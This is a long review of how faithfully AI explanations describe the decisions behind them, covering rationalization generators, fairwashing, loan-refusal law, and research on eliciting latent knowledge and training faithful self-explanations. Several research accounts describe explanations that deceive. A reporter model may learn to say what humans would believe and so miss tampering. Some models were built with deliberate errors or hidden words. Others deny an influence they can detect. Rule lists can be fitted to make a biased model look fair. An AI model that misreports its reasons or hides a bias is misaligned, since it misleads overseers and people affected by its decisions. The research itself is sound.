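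One of Lipton's examples was a game-playing agent paired with a separate text model trained on human players' explanations. He attributed the system to Krening and colleagues, including Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, who also worked on the 2017 Frogger paper. Lipton wrote that such explanations might not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they looked.

His warning assumes that an explanation can please readers without informing them, and that somebody relies on it for information. The first assumption holds for Frogger, because two agents that make the same move for different reasons get the same rationales. The second depends on where people use the system. The phrase about placating fits the Frogger generator only loosely, because its training doesn't reward pleasing readers. It fits a generator trained on readers' approval much better.

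Lipton accepts that post-hoc explanations can be useful. A diagnostic program could help a doctor by showing similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing from them about how the program works. He asks researchers to state what an explanation is for and show that it achieves this. The Frogger studies meet this standard for giving people confidence in the agent, but not for helping them understand why it acts as it does.

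### Why explain a black box at all?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to building a second model to explain a black box, by which she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equivalent to that model, and people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which ones.

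This works against explanations meant to reproduce a whole model, but a statement about one decision isn't meant to do that. "It would have gone up if the lane had been clear" leaves out nearly everything in the Q-table and may still be true.

Her other argument is more damaging to rationalization generators. Two models can make almost the same predictions from different information. Suppose a program predicts whether people leaving prison will be arrested again, using their age and criminal history but not their race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data Rudin worked with, so a second model that does use race could imitate the program fairly well. Its explanation would be that someone is likely to be arrested "because they are black", which is false about the program because it doesn't use race. She proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.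 Even that name doesn't fit the Frogger generator, which summarises what players said and doesn't predict any of the agent's moves.

Her remedy is to use a model that people can understand in the first place. That model must be about as accurate as the black box, and she has good evidence that this is possible in some fields. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs, to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well. In 2018 she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Her claim is mainly about data made up of meaningful items, such as the number of previous arrests, and most loan applications contain data of this kind.

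Interpretable models are harder to build for camera images and ordinary language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the difficulty to standard training, which optimises prediction and doesn't produce readable variables that the predictions depend on. For many driving models and chatbots, nobody can yet switch to an equally good interpretable model. The lack of an alternative doesn't make an invented reason any more accurate. Designers can instead admit that they don't know the reason, which is true but less satisfying to read.

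### What a plausible reason is evidence of

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wenshuo Wang grants that giving plausible reasons is an achievement but distinguishes it from explaining a decision. Wang would credit a model with decision prediction if it predicts people's choices correctly, and with rationale generation if it gives coherent, plausible accounts of those choices. Decision explanation also requires evidence that the account tracks what produced the choice. A system that combined a good predictor with a persuasive rationale generator could produce excellent predictions and rationales without explaining any decision.

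To claim more, researchers would have to say exactly what the account is meant to get right, and then show that it passes tests a mere rationalizer would fail. Suppose a language model predicts how people will bet and attributes their choices to a strong dislike of losses. Wang suggests changing the reference point, so that the same outcome counts as a gain instead of a loss, and checking whether the account still holds. The account should also do better than one from a narrator that is given the choice first and then writes about loss aversion because textbooks do. Success would support the account only for the task and population tested.

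The paper is about language models that explain *human* decisions, so its conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the frog. But the case for demanding evidence seems stronger with machines, because an experimenter can put the frog program back on the same square a thousand times, with and without the car. Nobody can rerun a person's choice with the same memories and one detail changed, so designers have less excuse for settling for a plausible explanation when a program makes the decision.

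Wang assumes that an explanation must reflect what actually produced the decision. People who think an explanation is whatever helps a user understand or act will reject that. The paper accepts their usage for text aimed at users, so long as nobody treats the text as evidence about causes. By this standard, the Frogger generator deserves credit for rationale generation. The 2017 claim of insight into *what* the agent is doing stays within that limit, but the 2019 claim of insight into *why* it made a decision does not.

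### Harm that nobody planned

In their later paper *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl separate two kinds of harm from explanations by intent. Dark patterns are designs that deliberately trick people, such as a website that hides the button for cancelling a subscription. Explainability pitfalls are harmful effects that the designer neither intended nor foresaw, including misplaced trust and exaggerated ideas of what a system can do. They add that someone who knows about a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern by using it deliberately.

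This is only partly self-criticism, because their example is the robot with the unlabelled Q-values, and they don't apply the idea to their own generated rationales. But the definition seems to cover those rationales too, since nobody intended the participant in the 2019 study to conclude from the wording alone that one agent was more prone to mistakes than the other.

Ehsan and Riedl say that a lack of intent doesn't excuse designers, and they ask designers to look for pitfalls in advance. They define a pitfall as unforeseen, so designers can't claim to be surprised by an effect that researchers have already published, though Ehsan and Riedl don't discuss this consequence. Existing research gives a company that launches a rationale generator in 2026 plenty of warning.

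One of their proposals is to encourage users to reflect on an explanation instead of accepting it, for instance by prompting them with what-if questions. This would help with the frog only if the answers to those questions came from the agent's policy.

### Fair-looking reasons for unfair decisions

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, studied deliberate misuse. They define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They call their technique "rationalization", although it involves no human justifications or free text. The explanation is a rule list, a short series of if-then rules with a default answer at the end. The list closely imitates a company's black-box model but treats people more equally, and the company shows it to anyone who complains.

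They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' chances of a given prediction:

unfairness = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) |

Here ŷ is the prediction and s is the group a person belongs to, such as men or women. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the rule list and the black box give the same answer. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that make the following sum small:

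(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · K

The error is the share of people for whom the list disagrees with the black box, and K is the number of rules. λ penalises long lists, and β sets how much weight fairness gets compared with agreement. For each setting, the program produced 50 candidates, and a dishonest company could pick the most convenient one.

| Black box's prediction | Black box's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
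|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 (US census, by gender) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Whether an offender will reoffend (Florida, by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

In both cases the rule list appears less than half as unfair as the model it supposedly explains. The Florida list hides the model's unfairness poorly, though, because it gives a different result from the model for one person in four. Complainants who compared their own results with the list would soon find the mismatches.

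Someone who complains alone is much easier to fool, because the explanation only has to match a single decision and look fair among people with similar records. With fairness weighted heavily (β = 0.9), LaundryML found a rule list for each of the 2,634 women it was tried on in the census data. Each list matched the black box's decision about that woman and showed no unfairness among the people most like her.

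A rationalization generator also explains one decision at a time, and it can produce a similar result even when the company is honest. Suppose a bank's loan officers have turned down women more often than men with the same finances, but have never said so in their letters. A generator trained on those letters learns to mention income and employment. If a scoring model has picked up the same bias from the officers' decisions, the generator will write respectable reasons for the model's refusals. Nobody has chosen a convenient explanation, because the letters used for training never mentioned the bias.

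Aïvodji and colleagues noticed a possible way to catch the deliberate kind. A rule list's fidelity tended to fall slightly when they applied it to people outside the group it was built for. An auditor could similarly compare the reasons in a bank's refusal letters to women with its decisions about men. If the bank keeps refusing women for low income but lends to men who earn less, the letters don't describe its actual rule.

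Even a true explanation can hide discrimination. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income. That may well be true, but the bank has left out that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough.

### Is a disclaimer enough?

The easiest defence to accept is that little is at stake. If a frog in a game says it moved because of a truck, a player who believes this explanation loses nothing even if it's false, and may enjoy the game more. Rudin mainly limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and finding faults in models. The defence doesn't cover the rescue robot in the 2017 paper, because its operator needs to know why it turned back.

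For more serious uses, a designer could tell readers that the text is a reconstruction. The label "AI-generated, may contain errors" would mislead them, because it suggests that the text normally reports the agent's reasons, with occasional mistakes. An accurate label would be closer to "A separate program wrote this text without any information about how the agent made its decision."

That label can clear the designer of dishonesty, but it can't make the text informative about the decision. A reader who takes the label seriously will stop treating the text as evidence about the agent. This does little harm in a game, where the text still entertains and may teach some tactics, but a rejected borrower would have nothing to act on. If readers still treat the text as the machine's reasons, the label hasn't worked.

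Readers may well continue to do this. Generated reasons impressed even students who had taken exams on reinforcement learning and knew far more than they could learn from a label. The Frogger studies didn't compare rationales with and without a label, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The wording is part of the difficulty. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that calculates a term of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. It writes down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before reaching 42. The program needs those numbers, but hardly anyone would call them an explanation of how it calculated 42. People are much more willing to call a language model's intermediate steps an explanation when they are in English. Levy and colleagues argue that names like "chain of thought" encourage this mistake, and they want researchers to adopt more accurate ones. By that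 reasoning, the Frogger team's change of name made the terminology more misleading, because "rationalization" at least suggested that the explanation might not give the real reason for a decision.

Rewording the explanation would probably be better than adding a label. "Players in this position often move right to get away from a car" is true, keeps everything the generator learned from its training data, and makes no claim about the agent. Nobody words the explanations this way, perhaps because they would be less appealing.

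Medical researchers have asked for more specific disclosure. According to *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, users of post-hoc explanations need to know which tasks the explanations are reliable for and where they become misleading. A developer can only tell them this after comparing the explanations with the model's behaviour, and the Frogger team never made that comparison.

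Another possible safeguard is to show a faithful explanation beside the readable one, as both Frogger papers suggest. This is feasible for a small Q-table but harder for large networks, because few methods are reliably faithful. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reviews methods that score how much each part of an input mattered, and finds that their faithfulness varies with both the task and the model. Where a faithful explanation exists, a writer could put it into plain language directly, and an invented reason would add only the risk of contradicting it.

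### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender's scoring system gives points for four factors, and she needs 120 points but gets 106. A text generator trained on old refusal letters receives her application and the outcome, and writes, "Your income is too low for the amount requested." This is plausible because low income is a common reason for refusing a loan.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Her shortfall |
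|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | 34 | none |
| Time at current address | 8 | 28 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| Payment record | 32 | 30 | none |

Her income score is better than that of the typical borderline applicant who got a loan. If the maximum income score is 45, even the highest salary would raise her total only to 115. With an average score for time at her address, she would have had a total of 126 and got the loan.

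The letter may lead her to work extra shifts for six months and apply again, when all she had to do was stay where she was. Lipton thought a useful explanation of such a decision should contain claims the person can disprove, and that disproving them should be able to change the decision. She could disprove the claim about income with a payslip, but her score would stay at 106.

#### Under US law

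Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must either send the applicant a statement of reasons automatically or tell the applicant of the right to request one (Federal Register, 2011). Legislators wanted applicants to learn something they could use. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* includes this applicant's problem, a short residence in the area, among its examples.

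Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors in that system, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose such a factor even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

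The letter about income fails this test. Income was in the scoring system, but it didn't count against her, and the letter omits the factor that did. A disclaimer wouldn't help, because she still wouldn't have received the actual reason. The rule against omitting a principal reason also applies when a bank uses a true statement about income to hide a demographic preference.

The rule is otherwise undemanding. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" would be enough. The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is the calculation in the table, which compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender can't usefully list every factor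 just to be safe.

The same standard applies to people. If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If an applicant passes the automatic score and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. A generator that receives only the application and the outcome has no information about which stage led to the refusal.

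The generator might still state the correct reason in a letter by luck, and that letter would be lawful as far as accuracy goes. But the lender could know this only by checking the scores, and after that it would not need the generator to supply a reason.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that lenders used to rely on, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), addressed complicated models. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, the regulator's position was that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by pointing out that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The second, from 2023, dealt with lenders' use of the regulator's sample refusal forms.

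Withdrawing the circulars didn't remove the duty to be accurate, which comes from the regulation and its commentary. A lender still can't satisfy the rule by ticking a reason on a sample form if it didn't actually use that reason. This is in an appendix to the regulation, in the copy that CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, last checked in August 2026. The circulars may also keep some influence in court, since the National Consumer Law Center advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using them (NCLC, 2025).

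#### Under EU law

It took longer to settle whether European law requires an explanation to be true. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In 2018, Rudin wrote that it was still unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Aïvodji and colleagues saw this as a loophole for dishonest companies.

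The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their personal data would have led to a different result.

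For the car loan, the lender could comply by explaining that a longer time at her address would have changed the outcome. The letter about income falsely implies that a higher salary would have changed it. The court wasn't considering machine-written text, but a reason the lender never applied seems unlikely to count as a principle "actually applied". If the lender claims that its scoring method is a trade secret, it must submit the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it she may see and can check the letter against the scores.

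Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person can request "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it would matter most if a loan officer had made the final decision with the help of the score. The applicant's income wasn't a "main element" of the refusal in any ordinary sense of the term, although the Act doesn't define the term.

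The right's start date is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that came into force a few days before then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The European Commission's original proposal delayed the sections of the Act that define and regulate high-risk systems, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. If the final text follows the proposal, the right to an explanation already formally applies, but the rule that makes a credit-scoring system "high-risk" does not. Until December 2027, a borrower whose refusal was fully automated has a stronger claim under the GDPR than under Article 86.

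## Can the explanation be tied to what the machine computed?

Training a generator on more human explanations won't tie its output to what the agent computed, because even the best possible generator gives each reason as often as people do. This does the most harm when the agent acts for a reason that no person has.

The library program sends a book for repair if its barcode begins with 7. No librarian has ever given that reason, so the ideal generator would never produce it. Training a real network on ten times as many librarians' notes would bring it closer to that ideal and make the true reason even less likely to appear.

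Someone could investigate the program, discover the barcode rule and add it to the notes, but the notes would then only repeat what the investigation found.

### The diamond in the vault

Giving the generator access to the machine's internal state doesn't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, explained why in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu.

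The report's example is a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor takes in camera images and a proposed series of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show. A planning program then chooses actions that lead to a video people would approve of. Suppose one series of actions lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor may have had to represent both the theft and the picture. The report calls this information latent knowledge.

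Engineers train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for videos they can judge. Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. The *direct translator* finds the information about the diamond in the predictor's state and puts it into words. The *human simulator* uses the same state to work out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that answer.

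Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get every one right. The translator and the simulator both score 1,000, so training doesn't favour either. Now suppose 10 of the videos showed only a picture of the diamond, and people didn't notice and labelled them "yes, the diamond is there". The simulator still scores 1,000, but the translator scores 990 because it correctly answers "no" for those 10. Mistakes in the labels therefore favour the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. More careful labellers would make fewer mistakes, but the two reporters would still agree on everything the labellers could judge and differ on tampering too subtle for them to detect.

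Christiano and colleagues considered changes to the training, such as penalties for reporters that are complicated or slow. For each change, they tried to describe a situation in which training would still produce the human simulator. For instance, the simulator could be the easier network to learn if the predictor represents the world in terms very unlike ours.

The human simulator is a rationalization generator with better access to the machine's computation, since it takes the predictor's whole internal state as input. It still gives the answer a human would give, because its training rewards that answer.

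Experiments have since made some progress. For their 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then looked for the correct answer using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than the ones used to train it. So a model's activations can reveal a correct answer even when its output is wrong. But the experimenters had built in the errors and knew the right answers, whereas nobody would know them in the vault scenario. A probe like this also outputs only "true" or "false", without giving a reason.

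Other researchers have looked for information about the machine that doesn't depend on people's opinions of its reasons, often by testing or recording what the machine does.

### Turning explanations into rules

One way to test an explanation is to follow it and see whether you do what the agent does. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), Terra, Ahmed and colleagues automated this test for explanations of when an agent takes each action.

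A user might ask an agent that adjusts the tilt of phone antennas, "When will you uptilt?" A language model turns the question into a database query, which retrieves the recorded states in which the agent tilted an antenna up. The program sorts each measurement into levels such as "low" and "medium", groups similar states, and keeps the conditions that the frequent states in each group share. A template turns these conditions into a sentence like "I do this action when interference is below medium and throughput is low". The language model only interprets the question. Terra and colleagues also tried having language models write the explanations, but the models left out some of the data and made errors in presenting the rest.

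The program then converts the sentences back into rules. If a state fits the conditions for several actions, the rules give the action the agent took most often under those conditions. If it fits none, they use the nearest condition. Researchers can then count how often the rules' action matches the agent's.

In MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the best rules matched the agent's action 94% of the time. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly predicted actions, was 89 out of 100. Averaged over four tasks, the best F1 score was 76. These figures somewhat overstate how good the explanations are, because the same 10,000 or so recorded steps were used both to produce the explanations and to test them.

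The team also let the rules control the system in place of the agent. In the antenna simulation, the agent earned a total reward of 11.08. Rules that matched its actions 70% of the time earned 10.88, while rules that matched 80% of the time earned 10.10. The rules that matched the agent less often earned more, so a high reward shows that the rules are a good policy but gives little evidence that they describe the agent's policy.

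The method can measure how well an explanation summarises behaviour. For example, a rationalization about cars would score badly on the script that moves right on every even tick. But the conditions in an explanation are only correlated with what the agent does. If throughput happens to be low whenever interference is high, the explanation may list both, even though the agent responds to only one.

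### Testing one claim at a time

Changing one thing and rerunning the policy can separate such factors. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built this into FAX, a system in which a language model drafts an explanation and then has to test it.

Their main experiments use Crafter, an open-world game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Suppose the draft states that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. FAX proceeds as follows:

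1. Split the draft into separate claims about the policy.
2. For each claim, record where it came from. A claim that rests on the language model's general knowledge, or on a method known to be unreliable, needs a test.
3. Plan a test that could contradict the claim. For the pickaxe, this could mean removing the iron from the game state.
4. Run the policy on the edited state. If the action changes as the claim predicts, the claim is corroborated. If it doesn't change, the claim is refuted.
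5. Write the final explanation, leaving out refuted claims and marking or dropping uncertain ones.

To test the explanation, a second language-model call derives five predictions from it, each of the form "if we changed this, the agent would do that". The experimenters make each change, run the policy and count the correct predictions. The policy's actual behavior determines which predictions are correct, so an explanation can't score well just by sounding sensible.

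FAX's explanations averaged 0.46 over 41 scenarios. The best of the other methods, a dashboard showing the output of several analysis tools, scored 0.20, and a language model with no tools scored 0.14. Kim and colleagues also checked whether the second round of writing could explain the gain. A version that revised its draft without testing any claims produced explanations that were just as fluent but scored 0.18, about the same as the unrevised draft.

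At a score of 0.46, more than half of the predictions still failed, although evaluator errors may account for some of the failures. The tests for each explanation are also based on its own claims, so simpler claims lead to easier tests. The experiments had no version that made the same number of extra queries to the policy without aiming them at particular claims, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the targeting. Nobody has yet tested these explanations on human readers.

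A second experiment shows how human knowledge can be mistaken for insight into a model. On three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.5, the language model with no tools scored highest, at 0.74. It had never examined the classifiers, but it could guess that high glucose predicts diabetes. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score dropped to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX's score went from 0.70 to 0.71.

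Editing one thing at a time can also mislead. Suppose a frog waits because two cars, one close behind the other, would each hit it if it moved up. If we remove either car, the frog still waits, so a single edit seems to show that the car didn't matter. Removing both would reveal the dependence, but someone has to think of trying it. An explanation can also go beyond what the test shows. If removing the iron changes the action, the action depends on iron. Whether the agent "prioritised" anything is an interpretation, and another policy could respond to iron in the same way in order to make a sword.

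FAX requires a policy it can run repeatedly and a state it can edit. Both are easy to arrange in a game, but after an assistant has sent an email and booked a flight, often only the log remains.

### Writing from the log

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) generate explanations from such logs. Their agents are language models that answer questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. The log, or execution trace, records each action and its result.

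The method breaks the user's question into separate requirements. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled and whether the log contains evidence that settles it. Each proposal must cite a log entry. A conventional program discards proposals whose citations fail its checks, then labels any mismatch between what the agent treats as settled and what the log supports. If the agent acts as though it had confirmed a date of birth, but no search result or note contains one, the program labels this "ungrounded". A language model turns the report into readable text only after these checks.

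A human annotator built reference reports for 32 traces directly from the logs. The method's reports captured 0.816 of their content on average, under a strict standard that counted any discrepancy as an error. When the same language model filled in the same form in a single step, without the intermediate checks, its reports scored 0.061 on average, and 74% of them scored zero. When language models explained the raw log, 46% of their accounts were judged unfaithful to it.

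This restores some of what MYCIN's users had. MYCIN's trace listed the rules that had produced its conclusion, but a language-model agent's log lists only what the agent did and wrote. It does not record the computation inside the network that produced each step.

Suppose a travel assistant finds two flights, books the more expensive one, and writes in its notes that the arrival time is better. An account based on the log can show that the assistant compared two flights and wrote this note. But if it actually chose the expensive flight because that flight appeared first in the list, the account will repeat a rationalization. Vineis and colleagues state that their method can explain only what the log records. The method is good for catching an assistant that claims to have checked a price but never did.

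### Rewarding the right mentions

The methods so far check or replace the machine's explanations without changing how it produces them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) changed how models explain themselves by rewarding them for mentioning things that had measurably changed their answers.

In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the experimenters add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Since only that word changed, it must have caused the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

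Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is 1 when M = I and 0 otherwise.

| | Explanation mentions "secretly" | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| "Secretly" changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| "Secretly" made no difference | 0 | 1 |

This reward depends on the model being explained, unlike anything in the Frogger training. The same sentence can receive a reward of 1 for one model and 0 for another, because the word may influence only one of them.

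To measure the result over a whole dataset, the team used the correlation between I and M. If n₁₁ is the number of cases where both are 1, n₁₀ the number where the word mattered but went unmentioned, and so on, the correlation is

φ = (n₁₁ n₀₀ − n₁₀ n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)]

In an example with 200 questions, the inserted word changed the answer to 100 of them. A model that mentions the word in 10 of those 100 cases and in 10 of the other 100 has an average reward of 0.5 and φ = 0, so its mentions carry no information about whether the word changed the answer. If training raises these counts to 83 and 17, the average reward is 0.83 and φ = (83 × 83 − 17 × 17) / 10,000 = 0.66. A model that mentioned the word every time would again have an average reward of 0.5.

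The experiments used two small open models and two kinds of insertion, single words and opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table gives φ before and after training, for new questions from the training datasets and for questions from two other datasets.

| Model and insertion | Same datasets, before | After | Other datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
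| Qwen3 8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, single words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Before training, the models' explanations were almost useless as a guide to whether somebody's opinion had swayed the answer, and afterwards they were fairly reliable. Cheah and colleagues say the improvement carried over consistently to other datasets, but for single words it hardly carried over at all.

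It is also doubtful whether training on one kind of insertion helps with the other. The paper reports that Llama reached 0.178 on opinions after training on single words. But its table gives 0.057 for that case and 0.178 for the reverse, training on opinions and testing on words.

The team measured only once, before training, which insertions changed a model's answer. Training may stop an insertion from changing the answer, and the reward won't reflect this. The team acknowledges that some of the improvement could come from the models' answers shifting towards the old measurements.

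The reward also checks only that the inserted word appears in the explanation. In one published example, a trained model picks the answer that someone giving directions needs to make sure they are accurate. Its explanation is that this person would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the answer, but it earns the full reward because it contains "tutorially", the inserted word that had changed the answer.

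Training models to recognize an influence did not reliably lead them to disclose it. The team also trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models got much better at this, but when asked for an explanation, they still tended to write that the word had no effect.

### More correct reasons, the same decisions

A reward for faithfulness can also improve a metric without improving faithfulness. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), a model follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. It might speak up because the group has accepted a wrong deadline. The model, Qwen3-8B, can either write out its reasoning before deciding or decide immediately.

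They trained one version with a reward for correct decisions. Another version got a bonus when its decision depended on its reasoning, which they tested by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the decision changed:

r = 1[decision correct] · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

Here dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. The first factor is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

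The conversations came with labels for the kind of help the group needed, such as a factual correction or a definition. The model's reasoning named the labeled kind of help 37.8% of the time before training, 42.5% after training for correct decisions, and 47.4% after training with the bonus. Mendi and Bent warn against presenting this as a gain in faithfulness, because the label describes the conversation, not what led the model to speak. A rationalization generator trained on the labels could match them 100% of the time.

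The bonus made no measurable difference on the tests that did concern the model's decisions, and the quantity it was meant to raise didn't go up. The team suggests that the bonus partly rewarded the model for depending on having some reasoning there, whatever it was about. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Without its usual stretch of reasoning, the model does what it does when deciding at once, and speaks almost every time. When the team compared shortened reasoning with filler to allow for this, they found that the content influenced decisions modestly. A similar control would be useful wherever experimenters delete a stated reason to see whether it mattered.

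They also used probes to find out when the decision appears in the model's activations. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case of speaking above a random case of silence, so guessing would score 0.5. Before any reasoning, the probe scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 that a classifier achieved from the text of the conversation alone. After the reasoning, it scored 0.98. For a version trained to decide at once, the probe scored 0.997 before the model produced a word. For the model that reasons first, this is evidence against pure rationalization, since the decision doesn't seem to have been there before it reasoned.

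But the model that gives reasons people can inspect was much worse at the job. It missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 8% for the version that decides at once, and was only slightly less likely to interrupt needlessly.

### Describing the activations

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. Since 2024, several teams have trained language models to turn activations into English descriptions.

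In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to take activations and a question in ordinary language as input and answer the question. The training tasks had answers the experimenters could check, such as what text came just before or after the point where they recorded the activations, so no one had to guess at a model's reasons.

The team then tested these "oracles" on models that had learned something in later training that their prompts didn't reveal. One such model played a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles could often recover what the models had learned, even though they had never been trained on activations from such models. On four tests of this kind, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that examine a model's internals, and they were the best method overall on three.

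Finding the secret word in the activations shows that the information is there, but it doesn't explain a decision, because a model may hold information that plays no part in its next action. Šekrst and Geld object that a natural language autoencoder's description can identify an activation but be wrong about what it does, and the same objection applies here. Mendi and Bent could detect their model's stated reason with probes after it had written its reasoning, but they warn that this may be only because the activations by then contained the text it had just written.

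*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also from 2025, comes closer to explaining what causes a model's output. Li, Guo and colleagues used existing analysis methods to establish facts about a model, including how much particular words in its input influenced its output, and then trained models to state those facts. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model could explain it, even if that model was more capable. This suggests that it learned partly from access to its own workings, not just from general knowledge about language models. But its explanations can be no better than the analysis methods that produced the answers it was trained on.

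### From reporting a cause to keeping a commitment

All these methods leave the decision unchanged and try to explain it accurately. The alternative is to make the decision follow the explanation. In current driving models, decisions follow explanations only weakly, even though the planners receive the stated reason as input. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, identify one cause, which is that recorded driving pairs each scene with one decision and one path, so a planner can learn to produce the right path from the scene alone and ignore the stated reason.

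The proposed remedy is to pair each scene with several decisions. A program uses the recorded drive to calculate how the car would have moved along the same route if it had stopped, slowed down, kept its speed or accelerated. It removes options that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The planner then has to produce a different path for each remaining decision, so it can no longer choose a path from the scene alone.

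The model states its decision as one of those four, together with a target such as the speed to reach. Zhang and colleagues call this a commitment. A fixed rule reads the planned path back into the same terms. For example, a path counts as stopping if the car's final speed is below half a metre per second. If d_t is the decision stated at moment t, a_t is the planned path, and Φ is the rule that reads a decision from a path, the "say-do gap" over N moments is

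gap = (1/N) Σ 1[Φ(a_t) ≠ d_t]

On recorded validation scenes, Commit2Drive's gap was 0.4%, compared with 66.4% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. In simulated driving, the gap was 1.8% for Commit2Drive, measured on a subset of ten routes, and 83.5% for MindDrive. Training without the alternative decisions raised Commit2Drive's gap from 2% to 25%, more than any other change the team tried.

The words and the path could agree just because both follow from the scene, as seems to happen in AutoVLA. So the team also forced Commit2Drive to state a different decision and checked whether the path changed to match. It did at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Commit2Drive also drove slightly better than MindDrive on the team's own hardware, so the coupling didn't obviously make its driving worse.

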